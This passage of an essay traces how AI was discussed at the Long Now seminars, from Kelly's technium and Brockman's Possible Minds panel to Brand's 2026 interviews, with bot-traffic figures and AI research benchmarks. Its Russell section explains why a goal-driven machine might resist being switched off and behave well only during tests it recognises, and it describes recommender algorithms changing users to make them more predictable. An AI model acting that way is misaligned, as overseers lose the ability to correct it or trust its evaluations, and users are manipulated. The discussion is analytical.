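Jonathan Stray broadly agreed the next day in *Weak AI Will Win*. He wrote that very bad things can happen in a huge system of stupid but autonomous programs, and that consciousness "really isn't the issue". But he doubted the darknet would work. As he understood the plan, any bots on the new network would have to be open-source and vetted, and he pointed out that vetting each program doesn't show how they will all behave together. He also thought people would hand over control on the new network, as they had on the old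 one, because millions of small efficiencies add up to a lot of power.

Stray's second objection looks even stronger now that people use AI agents to shop and browse for them. A network can check that an account belongs to a human, but that person can still have an agent do everything.

### Are bots most of the Net's users?

Suarez forecast that, at the growth rates of the time, bots would be the majority of the Net's users by 2010. The best recent figures put automated traffic slightly above half, so he was right that the bots' share would grow, but his date was much too early.

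Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, published averages for most of 2025. Humans made 43.5% of requests for web pages and non-AI bots made 47.9%, according to PPC Land's report on the data. Google's crawler, which gathers pages for both search and AI training, made 4.5%, and all other AI bots made 4.2% (Cloudflare, 2025). Bots therefore made about 56.5% of requests, and most of those requests came from the unintelligent kind of bot that worried Suarez.

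In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had passed humans "for the first time in the Internet's history", making 57.5% of requests. His company's 2025 averages suggest this had happened earlier, though the two figures may not be based on exactly the same requests. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts the bot share at 51% for 2024 and 53% for 2025. Imperva sells protection against bots, so it has an incentive to report high numbers.

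The network company Fastly attributed only 29% of web traffic to bots in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Manila Times' *Bots account for 29% of web traffic in Q3 2025, report says* (2026). Estimates differ this much because no provider sees the whole web and there is no standard way to count bot traffic, the analyst Rudy Yang told Osmonbekov (2026) in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*.

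Request counts are also a poor measure of users, because a person can watch a film for two hours while a crawler fetches thousands of pages. Tom's Hardware's *'Bots have now passed human traffic online,' Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) points out that humans still account for most of the time spent online. Nor can we use these numbers to test Suarez's main claim, since the software that decides who gets a mortgage could generate only a small fraction of traffic.

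### Kelly's technium

Kevin Kelly, Brand's co-host, spoke on 12 November 2014 about the "technium", his word for all technologies taken together as one self-supporting system. In *Technium Unbound*, Kelly (2014) explained the idea by describing how the artist Thomas Thwaites tried to build a toaster from scratch, smelting the copper himself. The toaster worked for thirty seconds, and Thwaites priced it at $2,000 next to others that cost about $30. Even a simple appliance relies on hundreds of other technologies, which also rely on one another, as when a hammer is needed to make a saw and a saw is needed to make the hammer's handle.

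Kelly proposed treating this web as a superorganism, like a beehive. A bee lives about six weeks and can't regulate its own temperature, but a hive keeps its temperature steady and has a memory that lasts for years. He looked for a technical definition of "superorganism" and found a good one on Wikipedia, which quoted him.

Kelly listed four signs of a superorganism: it regulates itself, its properties scale by regular mathematical laws, it never settles into equilibrium, and it behaves in ways none of its parts do. He thought the technium might have a little autonomy but needn't be intelligent or conscious, and compared it to a planet-sized mushroom. He called the larger whole made up of the technium, humanity and the natural world "Holos". Its three parts run at different speeds, an idea he credited to Brand and one that resembles Brand's pace layers.

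Kelly then distinguished two versions of the Singularity. In the strong version, which he associated with Kurzweil, people build a machine smarter than themselves, it builds a smarter one, and immortality follows. In the weak version, people create something at a larger scale than themselves and can't imagine what it will be like. Kelly rejected the strong version and thought the weak one would prove true. He expected superhuman AI to arise in the cloud, at the level of the superorganism, rather than in a single machine or company.

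His first objection to the strong version was that an exponential curve looks as if it is about to shoot up from every point on it, so the Singularity is always near. He was right about the curve, and this is a good reason not to use one to predict a date. But a smooth curve can still cross a threshold on a particular day, just as steadily warming water eventually boils.

Brand (2014) kept "the Singularity will always be near" in his summary, *Technium Unbound*, and wrote that for Kelly it "will never occur as an event". He left out the weak version of the Singularity, so readers would think Kelly had rejected the idea altogether. He also left out Kelly's second objection, which is the better one.

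### Thinkism, and a test of it

Kelly objected to what he called "thinkism", the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems that need experiments. A superintelligence could read all the medical literature, he said, and still not work out how to cure cancer just by thinking. It would need new data, which living things take time to produce.

There is now some evidence on how far intelligence can substitute for experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. The tested model could only propose experiments and interpret results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and used the best human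 attempt on each problem as the baseline. A model that matches the best expert's 40-hour result in 20 hours gets a multiplier of 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It needed roughly 17 hours where the expert needed 40. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

Two of the side experiments bear more directly on thinkism. In one, Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments rather than wait. It became about 1.38 times as efficient with its computing time, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain. In the other, they asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them. The models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between guessing that the next score will equal the last one and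 the limit set by random variation. So thinking can replace some experiments, but many results still differ from what the models predict.

The models also have gaps that Kelly might have predicted. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature, though the human experts produced none either. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check. TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by having models compare pairs of AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

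Kelly was right that experiments are necessary, but he underrated how much a better experimenter can learn from each one. The bigger problem for his argument is that the strong Singularity has two steps, machines that improve machines and immortality, and his objection to thinkism is much weaker against the first, which Vinge's argument depends on. A cure for ageing needs experiments on bodies, and a trial with five years of follow-up takes five years whoever designed it. Building a better AI needs experiments on computers, like those in TasteVal, which can finish in hours and run faster on faster chips. In Bigelow's terms, those experiments run on sequence. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and AI settled several famous problems there in 2026.

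### Brand's questions to Kelly

Brand opened by pointing out that Kelly had promised seven frontiers and shown only five. Kelly said it was a typo.

David Kemholz, an audience member, asked whether anyone could control the technium, and whether people should try. Kelly didn't expect people ever to control or understand it completely, any more than they would nature, and compared it to a child who grows up. Brand asked whether knowing the patterns in an uncontrolled system, as Darwin did, counts as understanding. Kelly agreed that people would keep learning about the technium and try to make it useful. He said nature had had four billion years to become wise and the technium perhaps two hundred years, but "we can teach it".

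Brand tested this with a recent *New York Times* article on missiles that choose their own targets, such as a tank, and kill whoever is inside. He noted that they break Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids robots to harm people, and asked Kelly how he dealt with such news. Kelly answered that if machines make decisions we don't like, "we have to teach them better", as parents do with children, and keep changing the algorithm until society approves.

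This is a poor answer to Brand's example, because a missile that destroys the right tank has done exactly what its owners taught it, and the people in the tank would probably object. Kelly's "we" leaves unclear who does the teaching. His comparison with children also works only if the mistakes are small enough to learn from. Earlier in the talk, Kelly himself had worried that countries had no rules for cyberwar.

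Brand asked whether such systems heal themselves. He remembered when people thought population growth would continue until everything broke. Instead, growth followed an S-curve, which rises steeply, then slows and levels off, and Brand expected the population to peak at about nine billion. "We didn't do that," he said, explaining that people had moved to cities for other reasons and had fewer children as a result. He asked whether a system as complex as the technium would limit itself in the same way.

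Kelly said he didn't know. He added that birth rates in India fell quickly where television arrived, and wondered whether other planets would show the same pattern. The question was important to Brand's own view because he had been looking since at least 2000 for things that might slow technology without anyone planning it. The population example shows that alarming growth can slow without a plan. But population growth slowed because parents wanted fewer children, and Brand didn't suggest what would slow technology.

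Brand then read out two questions together. David Lang, in the audience, asked which fact caused the theory the most trouble. Kelly himself had submitted the other, which asked what would be evidence that there is no superorganism. Kelly admitted that he had no very good answer to his own question, and he never named a fact in reply to Lang's. He suggested that it would count against the theory if a huge number of things stayed connected for a long time and never did anything unexpected. But any complicated machine sometimes surprises its owners, so surprises can't show that a machine is an organism.

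Brand suggested breaking the problem into mechanisms, as scientists had done with Gaia, James Lovelock's theory that life on Earth regulates the planet. They had tested Gaia's mechanisms one at a time, and some had held up. Brand said the Singularity rests on "a set of connected things all accelerating at a certain rate", and that this version of the idea is wrong if they don't all keep to the rate on the charts. He asked whether Kelly's theory had anything similar to test. Kelly predicted that a million people would suddenly gather somewhere within ten years, but he wasn't sure this would convince anybody. It shouldn't, because crowds that large gathered long before the internet.

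Brand's test was his sharpest point that evening, and it applies well to Kurzweil. The trends diverged because the price of computing fell more slowly than Kurzweil's charts projected, but capable AI still appeared, and software that can read arrived roughly on time. Failing the test therefore discredits the charts but doesn't show that the Singularity won't happen. Brand said only that "that particular version" would be wrong.

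Tyler Willis asked from the audience whether technology might eventually leave humanity with no role. Kelly was less worried than most, because people had learned to value other species for the knowledge evolution had stored in them, and he thought hard problems needed many kinds of mind. A few minutes later, when Brand asked about reviving Neanderthals, Kelly was delighted by the idea and remarked that humans had "probably murdered most" of the intelligences that once competed with them. This remark is a serious problem for his reassurance, because it describes the best precedent for a more capable mind meeting a less capable one.

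After an audience question from Nick Hodges about space, the talk turned to redesigning the human body. Brand called the genome a "ball of mud", programmers' slang for code with no clear structure, and asked whether Holos was another one and "not programmable". Kelly granted that parts of it would be beyond us but thought people could still influence a lot. He compared it to world government, which he considered inevitable, though its form was still open. This only partly answered Brand's question, because Kelly didn't say which parts people could program.

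Don Means, also in the audience, asked what Holos wants. Kelly said it wants to survive and to be "more of itself", and that it will take all the money, energy and brainpower it can get. Brand asked in what sense any of this was science. Kelly said it wasn't yet, and was still on the edge of poetry. He wanted people to begin by measuring the system's traffic and energy use. When Brand asked what would come after that, Kelly said people could train the system and guide its growth.

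Near the end, Brand asked whether there was any comfort in this, as a bee might find in a hive. Kelly hesitated, and Brand said, "You're not terrified by it. Many are." Kelly agreed that he wasn't. He imagined people writing odes to Holos or feeling awe at it, as they do in a cathedral or among redwoods, and hoped to make a Holos we could be proud of. He never explained why those who were terrified were wrong, though he had just described something that would take all the energy it could get and that nobody would fully control.

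## Machine learning and AI risk at the seminars since 2015

Vinge and Kurzweil had talked about machines that nobody had built yet, but by the mid-2010s people had AI on their phones. Blaise Agüera y Arcas ran a group at Google that made phone software, including face recognition to unlock the screen and a model that predicts the next word as someone types. In his Long Now talk, *What is Intelligence?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2025), he recalled that he had regarded this as narrow AI, not real AI. He had assumed that general intelligence would need some further trick, which people would discover by studying brains.

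### Kelly and Lloyd in 2016

Kevin Kelly returned on 14 July 2016 to describe a dozen trends that he considered inevitable over the next thirty years. Brand put AI first in his summary, *The Next 30 Digital Years* (Brand, 2016). Kelly expected people to add "artificial smartnesses" to everything and to use them as they use electricity. He thought these minds would be quite unlike human intelligence and unlike each other, and that people who worked with them would become "cyber-centaurs". Everyone would have to keep upgrading to avoid falling behind.

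Kelly was right that people would buy AI as a utility, but his prediction that virtual and augmented reality would succeed the smartphone hasn't come true so far. He also predicted that cities would look the same in thirty years, because "we will have rearranged the flows, not the atoms". This bears on Brand's earlier question to Kurzweil about whether anything will stay slow. It also fits well with Brand's pace layers, in which commerce changes quickly while streets and buildings hardly change.

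When someone asked Kelly what worried him, he named cyberwar, as he had in 2014, and added that disasters might have to happen before countries agreed on rules. In 2014 he had also called world government inevitable, but now he admitted that he had no idea how to bring it about.

Brand ended his summary with Kelly's cheerful "You are not late." Dylan Tweney, who was in the audience, called the same forecasts "a disturbing vision" in *A future we may not want* (Tweney) and described a world governed by alien AIs, with screens on every surface. Brand had also mentioned the screens, and that they would study the people watching them, but he did not object.

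Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, spoke about quantum computers later that year. An ordinary bit can be an electron in one place for 0 or in another for 1. In a quantum bit, or qubit, the electron is in both places at once. According to Brand, Lloyd expected quantum computers to grow from about 50 qubits to 5,000 in five to ten years, starting with special-purpose machines. He thought even small ones would help machine learning move beyond supervised learning, in which people label the examples, to systems that find patterns on their own.

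By 2020, the company D-Wave was selling a special-purpose machine with more than 5,000 qubits. Learning without labels also became common, as Lloyd expected, but on ordinary chips rather than quantum hardware. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and since the text already contains that word, nobody has to label it.

### Pinker and Rees

Two well-known speakers on humanity's prospects followed, and AI was marginal to both talks. The psychologist Steven Pinker spent most of *A New Enlightenment* (Pinker, 2018) showing that health, wealth, safety and much else have improved enormously over the last few centuries. The talk's summary doesn't mention AI. A year later he gave his view of AI in an essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (Pinker), which endorses the mathematician Norbert Wiener's opinion that the danger lies in what people make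 of the machine. Pinker wrote that no law of complex systems requires intelligent agents to turn into "ruthless megalomaniacs".

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, spoke on 14 January 2019. The text for his talk, *Prospects for Humanity* (Rees, 2019), lists AI, nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and terrorism as extreme threats covered in one of his earlier books. Rees argued more broadly that civilization is now its own greatest danger because it operates on the scale of the planet. Brand signed the Long Now Foundation's emailed announcement (2019), which is nearly identical to this text but lacks the sentence listing the threats. Somebody may have cut it for length. Neither talk page includes a question from Brand.

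### The *Possible Minds* evening

The series came closest to a proper debate about AI on 25 February 2019. John Brockman, a literary agent and publisher of Edge, had just edited *Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019), a book of 25 essays on AI. On stage he interviewed three of the contributors, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Kelly then ran the discussion and the audience's questions, according to the Long Now Foundation's page for the talk, also called *Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019). Brand signed the Long Now Foundation's invitation (2019), but the page has no summary by him, so it doesn't show what he thought of the three experts.

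According to an audience member's notes, published as steve.blog's *The Long Now Panel on Possible Minds* (2019), Brooks warned against judging AI's abilities the way we judge a person's. When a person does one task well, we can often guess what else they can do, but people wrongly make the same guess about AI. The warning still holds in 2026, when models that handle long programming tasks do worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Brooks also said that machines use incredible amounts of energy to learn compared with a child, but that what they learn can then be copied at no cost. The copying matters more, because a company pays for the training once, while every human expert has to start from scratch.

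Gopnik said that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is good at finding statistical structure in huge data sets, but that "now we see their limits at creatively thinking up new ideas". She thought three- and four-year-olds were better than the best scientists at working out causes.

Her remark about new ideas is out of date. In 2023 Google DeepMind's program FunSearch found a larger eight-dimensional cap set than mathematicians had. A cap set is a set of points, no three in a line, chosen from a grid that is three points wide in every direction. Lines that wrap around the grid's edges also count. FunSearch had a language model write short programs for building such sets, scored the results and gave the best programs back to the model to improve. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a similar system, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications,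 one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Both systems relied on huge numbers of attempts, but their results were new, and by 2026 AI was settling famous problems.

Gopnik's point about children holds up better. Children learn about causes by experimenting with physical objects, usually with very few examples, and a proof can be correct without any such contact with the world.

### Russell's machine that changes its user

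Russell used social media to explain how a machine can do what its owners ask and still cause harm. If a company rewards an algorithm for clicks, the algorithm can learn what people like, or it can change people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Nothing in its instructions favors the first method. Russell said extremists are more predictable, so the algorithm gets more clicks by turning people into extremists.

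This shows what the algorithm has an incentive to do, but it would take evidence about real users to show that it happened. Russell went much further, saying that such an algorithm "has destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy", though all three still existed at the time. The attendee who took the notes argued with him about it.

In his essay for the book, Russell applied the same reasoning to machines more intelligent than people. A machine can't achieve its objective if somebody switches it off, so staying on serves almost any objective. If its makers left something they care about out of that objective, they will want to switch it off, and stopping them will serve the objective. Pinker's remark about megalomaniacs doesn't answer this argument, because a machine pursuing a goal could resist without any lust for power. A better reply, and one closer to Wiener's view, is that people decide what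 to build and can test a machine before they trust it.

That reply depends on how good the tests are. By Russell's argument, a machine with a reason to stay switched on also has a reason to behave well during any test it can recognize. Passing would then prove little, and tests would be harder to disguise from more capable machines.

### Brand's endorsement

Brand praised the book in two sentences that Brockman published with the other endorsements. "Intelligences born and intelligences made have a lot to offer each other," he wrote, adding that the "contextual framing" in the essays would be crucial for that "beneficial blend".

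Brand had called the Singularity a frightening prospect in 1999, so the change of tone is striking, but it is weak evidence that he changed his mind. People write endorsements to help sell books, and his earlier fear was mostly about acceleration, with AI as one possible cause. He also made the benefit conditional on people getting the framing right, and the contributors hardly agreed on one. Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, wrote that continued progress could start a runaway process that "will likely kill everyone". Danny Hillis pointed out that corporations and nation states are already superintelligences of a sort, with goals that can differ from their creators' goals.

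### When Brand stepped back

Brand probably gave up his regular work on the seminars in the second half of 2019, the year to which his biography dates his withdrawal. In January, SF Station's *Prospects for Humanity* still described the series as "curated and hosted by Stewart Brand". His email that month offered "my summaries of all previous talks", but by February he had dropped the word "all", which may mean that he no longer summarized every talk. He was still signing announcements in June, when the Long Now Foundation (2019) invited people to hear the economist Mariana Mazzucato. He returned as a guest in *Floating Upstream* (Markoff and Brand, 2022) to discuss John Markoff's biography of him.

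Three other talks approached AI through fiction, engineering and animals. The novelist Ian McEwan spoke in 2019 about *Machines Like Me*, in which a couple lives with a humanoid robot whose morals are stricter than theirs. The Long Now Foundation later posted a clip of him discussing how people will come to trust AI. Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist who has argued that AI needs its own branch of engineering, spoke in 2020 about making AI responsible and secure. Kate Darling spoke in 2021 about *The New Breed*, her book comparing robots with animals, which people have long used for abilities humans lack.

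### Agüera y Arcas and the missing trick

By the time Agüera y Arcas spoke in September 2025, he had decided that "the nerds were right" to expect scale alone to produce intelligence, an idea he had once thought naive. He changed his mind because of Meena, a Google model that predicted the next word much as his phone keyboard did, but was far larger and could hold a sensible conversation.

He said that models had grown by a factor of about 1.25 a year from 1950, then by 3.72 a year once people saw that size helped. That shortened the doubling time from roughly three years to a little over six months. But there was no single day on which machines became intelligent. He argued that the people defining artificial general intelligence in 2000 would say it had arrived if they were shown a current model. In a 2019 clip from the Long Now Foundation, Gopnik had similarly predicted that AI would change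 humanity profoundly without our noticing. She was right that there would be no obvious threshold, but many people have noticed the change.

Agüera y Arcas also described an experiment much like the one Barricelli ran in 1953. His team filled each of 8,192 tapes with 64 random bytes. Only eight of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, so a typical tape had two instructions. The computer picked two tapes at random, joined them, ran the result as a program, separated them and put them back. Very little happened for millions of rounds. After five or six million, programs appeared that copied themselves, though nobody had written them or told the computer to look for them. The average run went from about two operations to thousands.

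Agüera y Arcas concluded that almost any universe with randomness and computation will evolve life, which is a lot to infer from a few small artificial worlds. He also hoped that people and AI would live in symbiosis, as cells do with the mitochondria that supply their energy. But he noted that a tape that can't copy itself gets overwritten by one that can. The comparison with mitochondria isn't entirely reassuring either, since they descend from free-living bacteria and can no longer survive alone, even if the symbiosis is good for the cell as a whole.

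Benjamin Bratton introduced the talk, and Brand had no evident part in it beyond founding the series. Kelly hosted Kate Crawford that November. According to the Long Now Foundation, she argued that technologies have long extracted more from nature than they restore, as when demand for latex to insulate cables devastated rubber forests, and Kelly asked her what a non-extractive AI would look like. In October 2026 Thurston and Agüera y Arcas returned to the subject of how cooperation might shape survival over the next 10,000 years.

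### "Arguing with robots"

Brand, now 87, talked about AI in two podcast interviews in early 2026, both mainly about his new book on maintenance. In *Stewart Brand on Maintenance as an Organizing Principle* (Carroll, 2026), he repeated his old prediction that people would end up spending most of their time "arguing with robots". An AI often answers a slightly different question from the one a person asked, and the person has to persuade it to answer the original one. Brand found this maddening but instructive, and said AIs were mostly "incredibly useful".

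In an interview with the economist Russ Roberts, Brand said that he used Google's Gemini for research and that it found sources he would never have found himself. He also expected AI to take over much of the dull work of maintaining software (Roberts, 2026). In his book, after quoting a philosopher on the affection between a rider and a horse, he wondered hopefully whether there might someday be "a vehicle that cares back".

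Roberts asked Brand whether AI filled him with hope or fear. Brand answered that AI was here to stay, like the personal computer and the internet, and that it would fail in small, big and global ways, some of them scary. He said people should embrace a new technology, find out what actually goes wrong and fix that. He called the failures people imagine beforehand creative but "irrelevant", because other things go wrong instead.

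This is very different from Brand's approach in 1999, when he wanted people to warn early and build in correctives. The newer approach works well for technologies if people survive the failures and can make repairs. Brand thinks civilization can recover in the same way. He told Carroll that a global civilization has no backup but is probably "extra resilient", because its parts differ and can learn from one another's collapses. But if the same few AI models run everywhere, the parts could fail together, and Vinge's "four hours" would leave little time to learn.

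Brand's book contains a good argument against waiting for real failures. It opens with three men in a 1968 round-the-world sailing race. Donald Crowhurst hoped for the best, neglected his boat, cheated and killed himself. Bernard Moitessier prepared for the worst, and Brand told Roberts that this "freed him". Moitessier had sailed the Southern Ocean before and knew what its storms could do, so Brand could argue that Moitessier was preparing from experience, but nobody has that kind of experience with machines more capable than people.
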